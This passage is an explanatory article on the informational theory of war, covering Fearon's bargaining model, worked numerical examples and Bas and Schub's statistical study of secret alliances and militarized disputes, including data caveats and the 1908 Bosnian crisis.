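# Quantitative evidence on hidden capabilities, secret alliances and the onset of war

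## What does the informational explanation of war say, and what would count as a test?

According to the informational explanation of war, war occurs because states hold private information about their strength or resolve and have reasons to misrepresent it. Private information is what a state knows about itself but its rival does not, such as the quality of its troops, a plan of attack or a third country's promise of help. Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses in fighting for whatever is at stake. The explanation is part of the bargaining model of war, in which war is a failed negotiation. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe the spread of this view among scholars as a change of paradigm, away from an older intuition that states at war are simply seeking victory.

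### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the argument in the form that most later work uses. Because war causes losses on both sides, both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or influence it ends with. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not only what a state had to gain from fighting.

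In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. Such a range of deals exists whenever there is some true probability of victory, the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain much, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

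Disagreement about strength can eliminate the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives $80 to both. This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he attributed the disagreement to national moods and a refusal to face facts. Fearon asked how rational leaders could come to disagree. People who reason well from the same evidence should reach the same odds, so the disagreement must come from evidence that only one side has.

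A state with evidence its rival lacks could share it, so private information alone does not explain war. But a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has no reason to believe such claims. A strong state may also do better to hide its strength if showing it would reveal how it plans to win.

The Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, fits the argument well. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japanese commanders had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than the Russians had on theirs, and they knew how a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. But Russia would have dismissed a mere claim of strength, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by revealing it. In July 1914, the uncertainty was about Russia's resolve. German leaders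 expected Russia to threaten war over Serbia whether or not it meant to fight (the secretary of state, Jagow, foresaw "some blustering in St. Petersburg"), so Russia's warnings did little to change their minds. Fearon chose these cases to show that the mechanism is plausible, so they are not evidence of how often it operates.

States can make themselves believed by sending messages that a bluffing state would be unwilling to send. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, building weapons and signing alliance treaties. But some of the most convincing messages are convincing because they create a real risk of war.

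### A worked example

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. War reduces each state's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize. B wins with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Slantchev and Tarar solve the general version of this game in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*.

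Start with B's choice. A weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of 0.3 or more. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and holds out for that. This leaves A with only two offers worth considering:

- If A offers 0.6, both types accept, and A keeps 0.4 for certain.
- If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7. A strong B fights, in which case A wins with probability 0.3, pays 0.1, and so expects 0.2.

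Let w be the probability A assigns to B being weak. The low offer is worth 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.5w, to A. This is more than the safe 0.4 when w is above 0.4, so A then makes the low offer, and war follows only if B is strong. If A had known B's type, it would have offered just enough for B to accept, and there would have been no war with either type.

A's dilemma is the risk-return trade-off: the choice between a generous offer that every opponent accepts and a tougher one that a strong opponent will reject by fighting. In Slantchev and Tarar's general formula, A gambles when it puts the probability that B is strong below

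(p_strong − p_weak) / (p_strong − p_weak + c_A + c_B),

where the p terms are B's chances of winning and the c terms are the two sides' costs of war. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which matches the result above. Higher costs lower the threshold, so A has to be surer of B's weakness before it takes the risk.

If A instead believes there is a 0.8 probability that B is weak, the result changes. A thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, so its overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. A strong B knows its own chance is 0.7. The two estimates sum to 1.24, and because A makes the low offer at this belief, the two states fight.

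A sum above one does not always mean war, though. At w = 0.2 a strong B and A still disagree, with estimates that sum to 1.06, but A prefers to play safe and offers 0.6. In this example the sum has to pass 1.12 before the disagreement is large enough, relative to the costs of war, to make A gamble. Nor do both sides have to prefer war to every possible deal. At w = 0.5 A values war at 0.35 and a strong B values it at 0.6, which leaves 0.05 of the prize to spare. A makes the low offer anyway, because on average it pays. (Whether fully rational states can fight *because* of mutual optimism is itself in dispute: Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, argue that it is never necessary for war when either side can start one.)

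A small change to the example produces war without mutual optimism. Suppose B wins with probability 0.7 whatever its type, and war costs an irresolute B 0.4 and a resolute B 0.1. B's minimum is again either 0.3 or 0.6. A gambles at the same belief as before, and a resolute B fights. Both sides agree that B's chance of winning is 0.7, so their estimates of their own chances sum to one. Fearon used the same logic to argue against Blainey that doubt about an opponent's willingness to fight can produce war between states that agree completely about relative power. A study of hidden *strength* therefore tests one branch of the informational explanation, and finding nothing would not rule out the branch about hidden resolve.

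### Three quantities under one name

Researchers have used the word "uncertainty" for at least three different things, which are distinct in the example. The first is how unsure A is about B's type. This depends only on A's beliefs, and a natural measure of it is w(1 − w), which peaks when A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. The second is whether B is stronger than A thinks, meaning the gap between B's true chance of winning and A's estimate of it. This depends on both states. The third is how random war itself is, which doesn't depend on what either side is hiding.

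The table shows how A's uncertainty and the disagreement relate to war, assuming that A's beliefs are right on average. This means that of the opponents A gives a 0.8 probability of being weak, four in five are weak.

| A's belief that B is weak | A's uncertainty, w(1 − w) | A's offer | Chance of war | Sum of estimates if B is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.09 |
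| 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.135 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.285 |

The risk of war does not rise steadily with A's uncertainty. A is equally unsure at 0.3 and 0.7, but war never occurs at 0.3 and occurs three times in ten at 0.7. From 0.45 to 0.5, A becomes slightly less sure, yet war becomes slightly rarer.

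Look also at the last column. As A grows more confident that B is weak, its disagreement with a strong B gets worse, and yet above the threshold wars become less common, simply because strong opponents are less common. A researcher who asks whether pairs of states with more uncertainty fight more, and another who asks whether states with more strength than their rivals suspect fight more, could get opposite answers from the same world. Only the question about unsuspected strength has a clean answer here. Once A is confident enough to gamble, a strong B always fights and a weak B never does. (To A, and to a historian who knows no more than A did, which type turns up looks like a coin toss, which is roughly Gartzke's point in *War Is in the Error Term*.)

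The randomness of war is called outcome uncertainty. Both sides share the same doubt about who would win, because war is partly chance or third parties may join. Suppose A and B both know that B would win with probability 0.5. The result is as uncertain as it can be, but B will accept 0.4 and A will give up to 0.6, so they can settle. If both know that the probability is 0.9, the range of possible deals runs from 0.8 to 1, which is just as wide. Shared doubt about the result therefore does not affect the prospects for a deal between states that do not mind risk, and it makes a settlement more attractive to states that dislike risk. Scholars have disagreed about what happens in practice. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub 2016) describes one literature in which randomness leads to miscalculation and another in which it leads to caution.

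The uneven pattern in the table also appears when there are more than two types of opponent. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), the state that makes the offer starts by treating every probability of victory from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With combined war costs of 0.2, as in the example above, its best offer leads to war 80 percent of the time. If it then receives one piece of bad news, such as a lost skirmish or a discouraging report from a spy, the variance of its belief falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, so by that measure it is less uncertain. But the chance of war rises to 84 percent, because the state softens its offer by too little to make up for the tougher opponent it probably faces. Good news reduces the variance by the same amount and lowers the chance of war to about 67 percent. Averaged over the two kinds of news, the risk drops only to about 76 percent. Fey concludes that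 a test looking for the average effect of information may find nothing, or find conflicting results.

A further complication is that states influence how much their rivals know. Meirowitz and Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, show that states can have reason to keep each other uncertain about their military capacity even though this creates a risk of war. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can pay to learn its own strength privately, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. In their model, war is most likely when this learning is moderately costly, even though private information is more common when learning costs little. They infer that a simple correlation between private information and war is hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining models.

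### The main rival explanation

Fearon described a second mechanism, the commitment problem, which requires no secrets. It arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater strength later. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.6 every year after that, and both states know it. A would promise B good terms forever in return for being left alone this year. But nobody can enforce that promise, and B knows that A will demand more once it can. The most A can give B is the entire prize this year.

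Whether that is enough depends on how far power will shift. In Fearon's model B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c_B is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight each state puts on next year relative to this one. With δ at 0.9 and c_B at 0.1, the left side is 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.001, so B attacks. Had A's chance been going to rise only to 0.33, the left side would have been slightly negative and a concession this year would have kept the peace.

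No one in this account is mistaken about anything. B fears the peace it would have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. Powell (2006) extends the mechanism further, arguing that supposedly indivisible prizes are also commitment problems rather than a separate explanation of war.

The two mechanisms are hard to separate because a state that arms in secret has hidden strength and is also, very often, a rising power. Their effects differ when the secret gets out. In the worked example, a state that learns it faces a strong opponent makes a better offer and there is no war. If it learns instead that the opponent will be much stronger next year, the discovery may lead it to attack.

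### From the model to a test

A good test therefore starts with something that one state knew at the time and its rival did not, and with a record of whether it made that state stronger or weaker than the rival believed. Hidden strength should make war more likely, but hidden weakness should not, because a weak B in the example accepts whatever A offers. Visible strength is a useful comparison because a rival can adjust its offer to it. The danger should end once the rival learns the secret, unless a commitment problem then creates a new one. Gibilisco and colleagues cite one study of such a change in knowledge, Tchaouchev's work on fifteenth-century artillery, which found that early doubt about what cannon could do fuelled conflict and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it.

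Researchers have concentrated on secret treaties and some secret mobilizations, largely because few other secrets leave a systematic written record. Where there is no such record, they have used proxies such as the balance of visible power, which make it much easier to confuse the three quantities above.

### The data

Most of the statistical studies use the dyad-year as their unit, meaning one pair of states observed in one year. France and Germany in 1905 are one observation, and France and Germany in 1906 are another. The example table in *Add Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) alliance data*, a help page for political scientists' software, has 2,139,270 rows, with each pair entered once in each direction. In nearly all dyad-years, no war begins.

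Researchers usually try to predict the start of a militarized interstate dispute (MID), which is a threat, display or use of force between states, ranging from a warning to full war. The main source is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. MIDs correspond only loosely to war in the model. Many involve only a threat or a show of force, and a show of force may be the costly message by which a state convinces its opponent and avoids war. Extending a finding about MIDs to war therefore requires further evidence.

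The quality of the records is also in dispute. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little changed more than 72 percent of the original entries in an earlier release and proposed dropping 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total. *Rationale for Militarized Interstate Confrontations (MIC) Dataset* (2023), which introduces a competing dataset, criticizes the entries from before 2002 even more strongly. The Correlates of War Project has not systematically coded who acted against whom for the years before 1993, so researchers must either assume that all states on opposite sides of a dispute confronted one another or identify the interactions themselves. Most of the historical record of secret diplomacy falls in those years. Careless coding is usually more likely to obscure a real relationship than to create a false one, but researchers can't rely on this if the errors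 cluster around the great powers, which also signed many of the treaties.

Researchers mostly measure visible power with the CINC score. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* defines it as the average of a state's shares of six world totals: military spending, troops, energy use, iron and steel output, total population and urban population. The score runs from 0 to 1, and peacesciencer's *cow_nmc* help page gives the United States in 1945 as the highest case. Correcting one mistyped figure for Russian troops in 2000 lowered Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. A larger limitation is that CINC measures only the quantity of a state's resources. It leaves out the state's war plans, the skill of its army and the intentions of its friends, which are what Fearon had in mind as private information.

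Data on alliances come from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project. QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, describes version 5.1 as covering military alliance agreements from 1815 to 2018. The project's coders record whether members promised to defend one another, join an attack, stay neutral, refrain from attacking one another or merely consult, so an alliance in these data may not add to a state's fighting strength. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, points out that states often sign such agreements because they do not like each other very much. Russia has had the most alliances since 1815, with 157, almost as many as France and the United Kingdom combined. A secret alliance is a military pact whose existence is kept from outsiders, and the advantage it gives a state depends partly on whether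 the members promised to fight or only not to attack one another.

### Reading the estimates

The usual statistical tool is logistic regression, or logit, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A logit coefficient is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds when one factor increases by one unit and the others in the model stay the same. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is easier to interpret. A coefficient of zero gives an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association.

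A hypothetical coefficient of 0.5 for having a secret ally gives an odds ratio of 1.65, which means the odds of a dispute are 65 percent higher. If the yearly chance of a dispute was 0.5 percent, it rises to about 0.82 percent, which is a large proportional increase but still a very low probability. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities for rare events but not for common ones. The same odds ratio raises a probability of 40 percent to about 52 percent, an increase of less than a third.

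A 95 percent confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. With a standard error of 0.2, the coefficient of 0.5 has an interval from 0.11 to 0.89, or odds ratios from 1.11 to 2.44. With a standard error of 0.3, the odds ratios would run from 0.92 to 2.97. Since that interval includes 1, the data would be compatible with no association, but also with nearly triple the odds, so it would be wrong to report that secret allies make no difference. The width also depends on how the researcher treats repeated observations. France and Germany in 1905 and in 1906 are hardly independent observations, and an analysis that treats them as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow.

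A confidence interval, however narrow, covers only sampling error. It does not account for a selection effect, the bias that arises when states with a trait, such as a secret ally, already differed from other states in how likely they were to fight. Comparisons of states with and without secret allies are open to this bias because a government that expects conflict has more reason than most to seek an ally and to keep the alliance secret.

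## Are disputes more likely when a state has secret allies?

Disputes are more likely, though still rare, when a state has secret allies. Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, estimate that two states ordinarily have a 2.7 percent chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year, and about a 4.3 percent chance if one of them has stronger secret allies than its rival expects. Earlier researchers had often inferred optimism after a war had broken out, which makes it hard to show that the optimism came first. Bas and Schub instead looked for treaties that one government had signed and its rival had not seen. They describe their study as the first systematic test of mutual optimism to measure secret capabilities directly.

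### Why a secret ally counts as hidden strength

In the bargaining model, hidden strength leads to war only if three conditions hold. The rival must not know about the strength. The state must have a reason to keep it secret, because otherwise it would reveal it to get a better offer. The state must also expect to be able to use the strength in a war, because otherwise it has no reason to hold out for a better offer. Bas and Schub argue that secret alliances meet all three conditions.

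Some secret treaties stayed hidden from the states they concerned. In the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, Germany and Russia each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary without provocation. According to the online archive German History in Documents and Information, the treaty had a protocol that stayed secret until the First World War. The protocol was hard to reconcile with Germany's promises to its allies, including Austria-Hungary.

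States that keep an alliance secret give up any deterrence it might have provided. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) uses a formal model to explain why they might do so. In the model, an alliance combines its members' forces, but a public treaty also shows outsiders which states are on the same side. A government may learn from a new treaty that a country it took for a friend is an adversary. When states are very unsure of one another's loyalties, the harm from revealing this outweighs the gain in deterrence, so allies keep their treaty secret.

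In *Secrecy among Friends*, Kuo (2020) proposes a different motive, that governments hide treaties mainly to keep existing allies content. If a state with a secret partner signs a public treaty with another state, the secret partner will wonder why it did not get the same open commitment and whether it is now the less valued ally. To avoid this, partners press for every later treaty to be secret too. In Kuo's statistical analysis, states with secret pacts are more likely to make their next pact secret.

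Bas and Schub's test can work whether a government hides a treaty out of habit or to keep it from a specific adversary, because a rival is equally ignorant of the treaty in both cases. But the comparison proves less in the second case, because the government may already expect trouble, whereas one acting out of habit may have no particular quarrel in mind.

The third condition is that the state expects its ally to honour the alliance. When Bas and Schub wrote, the usual estimate was that allies honoured about 75 percent of alliances tested by war. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) uses updated data covering two centuries and puts the figure at about two-thirds, which is still high enough to make a secret ally valuable. The rate for secret alliances may be higher. Doubts about a public alliance can encourage a rival to attack, so the public alliances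 that get tested in war are probably less reliable than average. Secret alliances aren't selected in this way, because rivals don't know about them.

### How common secret alliances were

Bas and Schub take their cases from the ATOP alliance data, in which they find 36 secret pacts between 1815 and 1956. They count a pact as secret only if all its articles were secret. By this definition, about 20 percent of pacts were secret.

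Kuo's figure is far higher, with more than 80 percent of alliance ties partly or completely covert between 1870 and 1916. The two figures are compatible because Kuo includes public treaties with secret clauses, looks only at the decades when secrecy was at its height, and counts each pair of allies separately, so a two-member treaty counts once and a four-member treaty counts six times. Kuo finds hardly any secret pacts in the ATOP data outside those decades, but a separate collection of treaties that goes back further shows they were also common between 1715 and 1755.

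Scholars disagree about why secret alliances disappeared. Bils and Smith argue that after the Second World War, the division of the world into two blocs left much less doubt about who was on whose side, and nuclear weapons made public alliances a more powerful deterrent. But in *Following the Leader*, Kuo shows that secrecy fell steeply after the First World War, a generation before either change. The Cold War therefore cannot explain why secret alliances first became rare, though it may explain why they did not return.

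Because secret alliances were concentrated in one period, most of the evidence on hidden strength comes from about half a century of diplomacy. The period also affects what governments would have suspected. In 1890, most alliance ties were at least partly secret, and a foreign minister would have been foolish to assume that a rival's public treaties were its only ones. There was much less reason for suspicion in 1850.

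### How Bas and Schub measure optimism

The measure compares what each side thinks its chance of winning would be. Bas and Schub calculate it as follows:

1. Add up the state's own CINC score and the scores of all its allies, public and secret. Leave out any ally that is also allied to the opponent.
2. Add up the opponent's CINC score and the scores of the allies it is publicly known to have.
3. Divide the state's own total by the two totals combined. The result stands for the state's estimate of its chance of winning.
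4. Do the same from the opponent's side, and add the two estimates together.

If neither state has a secret ally, both base their estimates on the same forces, and the two estimates sum to one. A state with a secret ally counts that ally's forces in its estimate but its rival does not, so the sum rises above one.

Suppose A and B each have a CINC score of 0.10, and B has a secret ally with a score of 0.05. A doesn't know about the ally, so it estimates its chance of winning at 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. B counts its ally and estimates its own chance at 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, so the two estimates add up to 1.1.

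In this simple version, A is rather naive because it never suspects a secret ally. Bas and Schub therefore have each state assume that its opponent can secretly call on 2.8 percent of the world's unattributed capabilities, meaning those that do not belong to either state or to an ally the estimating state knows about.

In the example, A can account for 0.20 of the world's capabilities. It adds 2.8 percent of the remaining 0.80, or 0.0224, to B's side, and its estimate falls to 0.10/0.2224, or about 0.450. B can account for 0.25, because it also knows which side its secret ally is on. It adds 2.8 percent of the remaining 0.75, or 0.021, to A's side, and its estimate becomes 0.15/0.271, or about 0.554. The two estimates now sum to 1.003, so the correction has removed almost all of the optimism.

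| Case (A and B have 0.10 each) | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret ally, no suspicion | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| B has a secret ally of 0.05, no suspicion | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.100 |
| No secret ally, each suspects one | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.899 |
| B has a secret ally of 0.05, each suspects one | 0.450 | 0.554 | 1.003 |
| B has a secret ally of 0.10, each suspects one | 0.450 | 0.626 | 1.075 |

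With the correction, a secret ally produces optimism only if it is stronger than the rival already feared. In this example the ally needs a score of at least about 0.048, close to what Russia had in 2000 on the corrected data. The sum can now also fall below one, which happens when each state fears allies that the other does not have. The model gives no reason to expect a war in that case.

The correction is the same for every pair of states in every year, which is hard to reconcile with the history of secret alliances. If A and B had been states in 1890 and had suspected twice as much, the correction would have been 5.6 percent, and the same secret ally of 0.05 would have given a sum of only 0.92. Bas and Schub's method may therefore find optimism in the decades when experienced diplomats were least likely to be surprised, and miss it in quieter periods, when even a small secret ally would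 have surprised them.

The calculation also treats a state's chance of winning as equal to its share of the forces, which leaves out skill, planning and geography. It counts an ally at full strength, as if the ally were certain to fight. If B thinks there is only a two-thirds chance that its ally will come, its estimate in the simple version falls from 0.6 to about 0.567, and the two states' estimates add up to 1.067.

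Adding up forces also works better for promises to fight than for promises of neutrality. If A relies on a strong friend that has secretly promised B to stay out, A counts the friend's forces on its own side and B does not. With 0.05 for A and 0.10 each for B and the friend, A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.67. The sum is 1.27, higher than any in the table, although B has no hidden forces. The Reinsurance Treaty was a promise of this general kind.

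### The comparison and its results

The main analysis covers 24,886 dyad-years between 1816 and 1923. Bas and Schub include only politically relevant pairs of states, usually defined as neighbours and pairs that include a great power. This excludes pairs like Bolivia and Siam, which had neither the means nor a motive to fight each other and whose inclusion would make peace look more common.

The outcome is the onset of a militarized interstate dispute. Bas and Schub count a pair of states only if both were in the dispute from the beginning. Allies join each other's disputes, so counting latecomers would link secret allies to conflict simply because they had kept their promises. Bas and Schub also control for the two states' relative power, proximity, types of government and any alliance between them.

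Bas and Schub estimate four models and conclude that their tests "strongly support" the theory. They measure optimism in two ways, and the evidence is much stronger with one measure than with the other.

The stronger result comes from a yes-or-no measure of whether a pair of states was mutually optimistic. When it was, the yearly chance of a dispute rose from 2.7 to about 4.3 percent. That is a logit coefficient of about 0.48, or 62 percent higher odds. In the working-paper version of the study, the 90 percent interval for the increase runs from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The more usual 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 2.7, which still excludes zero. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, a summary of the published article, gives the same two percentages. Bas and Schub have deposited their replication data in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive.

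A difference of 1.6 points in a year adds up if the secret lasts. Over ten years, a pair with a yearly risk of 2.7 percent has about a 24 percent chance of at least one dispute. With a yearly risk of 4.3 percent, the chance is about 36 percent. (This treats each year as independent of the last, which is generous, since quarrels tend to recur.)

The second measure uses the sum itself, so a pair at 1.2 counts as more optimistic than a pair at 1.1. Its coefficient in the working paper is 0.38, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to 0.77, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Chicago Policy Review reports that the yearly risk is 2.6 percent when the sum is 0.8 and 3.1 percent when it is 1.3. A coefficient of 0.38 gives the same figures, so the published result appears to match the working paper for this measure too.

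The estimated risk rises by only half a percentage point, which is a small effect for a very large change. On the corrected formula, two states with scores of 0.10 and 0.005 would have a sum of about 0.8 if neither had a secret ally. To reach 1.3, a state with a score of 0.05 facing a rival with 0.10 would need a secret ally with a quarter of the world's measured capabilities, which would be enough to transform almost any war.

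If hidden strength causes disputes, a lot of it should be more dangerous than a little, so the weak result for the sum is some evidence against the theory. But the result may understate the relationship, because CINC scores are a crude measure of how much an ally would add, and such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The calculation also assumes that a move from 0.8 to 0.9 is as dangerous as a move from 1.1 to 1.2. In the bargaining model, only the second should matter, because neither side is overconfident in the first.

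The relationship could also look *stronger* than it is, because the sum partly measures how big the two states are, and big states may get into more disputes for other reasons. Two states with scores of 0.005 each and no secret allies have a sum of only 0.27, because 2.8 percent of the rest of the world is a much larger force than their own. Two states with 0.10 each and no secret allies have a sum of 0.90. Taking account of relative power does not help, since both pairs are evenly matched. The yes-or-no measure suffers less from this problem, because neither pair counts as optimistic.

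There is less evidence here than the number of observations suggests. Optimism is present in 8.1 percent of the dyad-years, or about 2,000, but these come from no more than 36 treaties. A five-year treaty between two states with six relevant rivals each can affect 60 dyad-years by itself. The result could look quite different if a few treaties had coincided with decades in which their members had unusually many disputes.

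Chicago Policy Review suggests that the true effect may be larger than the estimate, because the data omit undiscovered secret alliances and public alliances with secret clauses. The comparison group therefore includes some optimistic pairs, but this probably makes little difference. Even if they made up 5 percent of the group and had the same 4.3 percent risk as the known ones, the risk for the rest would be about 2.6 percent instead of 2.7.

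Comparing pairs of states with and without secret allies could understate the harm of secret alliances even more if these alliances also endanger states that have none. Bils and Smith find in their model that secret alliances weaken the deterrent effect of public ones. Pairs without secret allies would then be more likely to fight than they would have been in a world without secret treaties, and the comparison would miss that part of the harm.

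### How many disputes could secret allies explain?

Secret allies can explain only a small share of all disputes, despite the increase of more than half in the yearly risk, because most pairs of states in most years were not optimistic in Bas and Schub's sense.

The share can be worked out from the figures above, on the assumption that the whole association is causal. Take the 24,886 dyad-years and apply the estimated risks:

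- Optimism is present in 8.1 percent of them, or about 2,016. At a risk of 4.3 percent, these produce about 87 disputes.
- The other 22,870 have a risk of 2.7 percent and produce about 617 disputes.
- Without any optimism, the 2,016 would also have had a risk of 2.7 percent and would have produced about 54 disputes.

Optimism therefore adds about 32 disputes (2,016 × 0.016) to a total of about 704, or 4.6 percent. Even among the 87 disputes between optimistic pairs, more than 60 percent would have happened anyway. These figures show the scale of the effect but are not counts of actual disputes, since the risks of 2.7 and 4.3 percent are for pairs that are alike in other respects. Across the 90 percent interval, the share ranges from about 2 to 7 percent.

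The share of disputes that this effect explains depends heavily on how common secret alliances are. If optimism had been present in a quarter of dyad-years, as it may have been at the height of secret diplomacy, the same effect would account for about 13 percent of disputes. After 1945, when states had almost no secret alliances, it would account for almost none. Disputes continued after secret alliances went out of use, so secret alliances can't have been necessary for them.

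The 5 percent covers only secret allies, which are one kind of hidden strength. It leaves out secret weapons, war plans, troop quality and everything that a state hides about its resolve, so it is not a limit on the informational explanation as a whole. These other factors could contribute much more or almost nothing, and Bas and Schub's data are not enough to determine which. The estimate is also for disputes in general, and the share of *wars* that secret allies explain could be higher or lower.

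### The Bosnian crisis of 1908

Bas and Schub illustrate their theory with the Bosnian crisis. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had occupied for thirty years but which still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia, which also hoped to gain the territory, protested with Russia's support.

As Chicago Policy Review retells the argument, Serbia did not know that Austria-Hungary had a secret alliance with Germany, and expected it to fight alone. Serbia thought Russian support would give it the advantage, while Austria-Hungary counted on German support to reverse that advantage. In terms of the measure, Austria-Hungary added Germany's forces to its own side and Serbia did not, so their estimates summed to more than one. Bas and Schub argue that these conflicting expectations about Germany made the crisis worse.

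The states settled the crisis without war. In March 1909 Germany pressed Russia to accept the annexation, Russia gave way, and Serbia had to follow. (Chicago Policy Review is wrong to say that Serbia started a war.) The episode is an example of a dispute, which is what the statistical analysis counts. The outcome fits the informational explanation fairly well. Once Germany made its position clear, the other side lowered its demands, just as state A in the bargaining model makes a better offer when it learns that B is strong.

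However, the alliance was hardly a secret by then. Germany and Austria-Hungary had signed it in October 1879. According to notes on the treaty in GHDI, the German emperor told the Russian tsar about it privately in a letter of 4 November that year, and an official German gazette printed part of the text on 3 February 1888. The newspaper report *Austro-German Alliance* described the publication in Berlin and Budapest as an attempt to dispel doubts about the treaty's character. Under the main terms it reported, each country would aid the other with its entire military strength if Russia attacked, but would stay neutral if another power attacked, unless Russia joined in.

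People in Belgrade and St. Petersburg could have known from news reports twenty years earlier that Germany had promised to defend Austria-Hungary against Russia. Germany and Austria-Hungary published the treaty to show their strength and deter Russia, as Fearon would expect of states that can make a threat believable.

The treaty's published terms were defensive, and they did not make clear whether they applied if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia and Russia then came to Serbia's defense. Germany might have called that a Russian attack on its ally, or it might have said that Austria-Hungary had brought the war on itself. Serbia and Russia could well have misjudged how Germany would respond. But that would have been a mistake about Germany's resolve, and they could have made it even if every treaty had been fully public.

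The case also raises the question of whether the data keep counting a treaty as secret after it has leaked or the parties have published it, which may happen long before it expires. If they do, some of the 2,000 or so optimistic dyad-years involve rivals who knew what they were facing, and hidden strength cannot explain any extra disputes in those years. If those pairs had no more disputes than others, including them makes the effect of real secrets look too small. If they had just as many as pairs whose treaties stayed hidden, then the better explanation is the kind of states that signed secret treaties, or the times in which they signed them.

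## Could something other than hidden strength explain the secret-alliance result?

Yes, states may sign secret pacts because they already expect to fight. They would then have had more disputes than other states even if their rivals had known about every ally. Lindsey (2016) makes this criticism of Bas and Schub's study in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, suggesting that some states ally secretly "because of pre-existing hostile intent".

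States that already want a war may form a secret alliance to prepare for it, as France and Piedmont-Sardinia did before their war with Austria in 1859. Napoleon III and Cavour, the Piedmontese prime minister, met privately in July 1858 and agreed to provoke Austria into a war over northern Italy. They put the alliance into a secret treaty in January 1859, and the war had begun by the end of April. Hidden strength may have played a part, since Austria might have been more careful if it had seen the treaty. But the allies had agreed to provoke the war months before they signed it.

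In *Secret alliances* (Millard 2025), a book on why states make and end such pacts, Millard suggests that two states commonly ally in secret when bargaining with a third state, the target, has broken down. In those cases, the pact cannot have caused the bargaining to fail.

A small number of such cases could account for the whole association. By the estimates in the previous section, secret allies added about 32 disputes in roughly a century, from no more than 36 treaties, which is less than one extra dispute per treaty. If most of the treaties were signed ahead of a single dispute that the signatories already expected, secret alliances would be associated with more disputes without having caused them.

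### Five checks

Bas and Schub try to address this selection effect by repeating their analysis on narrower sets of pairs or pacts. The table compares the results with their main estimate for the yes-or-no measure of optimism. The last column shows each coefficient applied to the ordinary yearly risk of 2.7 percent, to give a sense of scale.

| Analysis | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Yearly risk of a dispute |
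|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.48 | 1.62 | 4.3% |
| Without recent signers | 0.38 | 1.46 | 3.9% |
| Defensive pacts only | 0.36 | 1.43 | 3.8% |
| Only pairs with alliances | 0.44 | 1.55 | 4.1% |
| Pacts aimed at the opponent | 0.31 | 1.36 | 3.6% |
| Pacts not aimed at the opponent | 0.83 | 2.29 | 6.0% |

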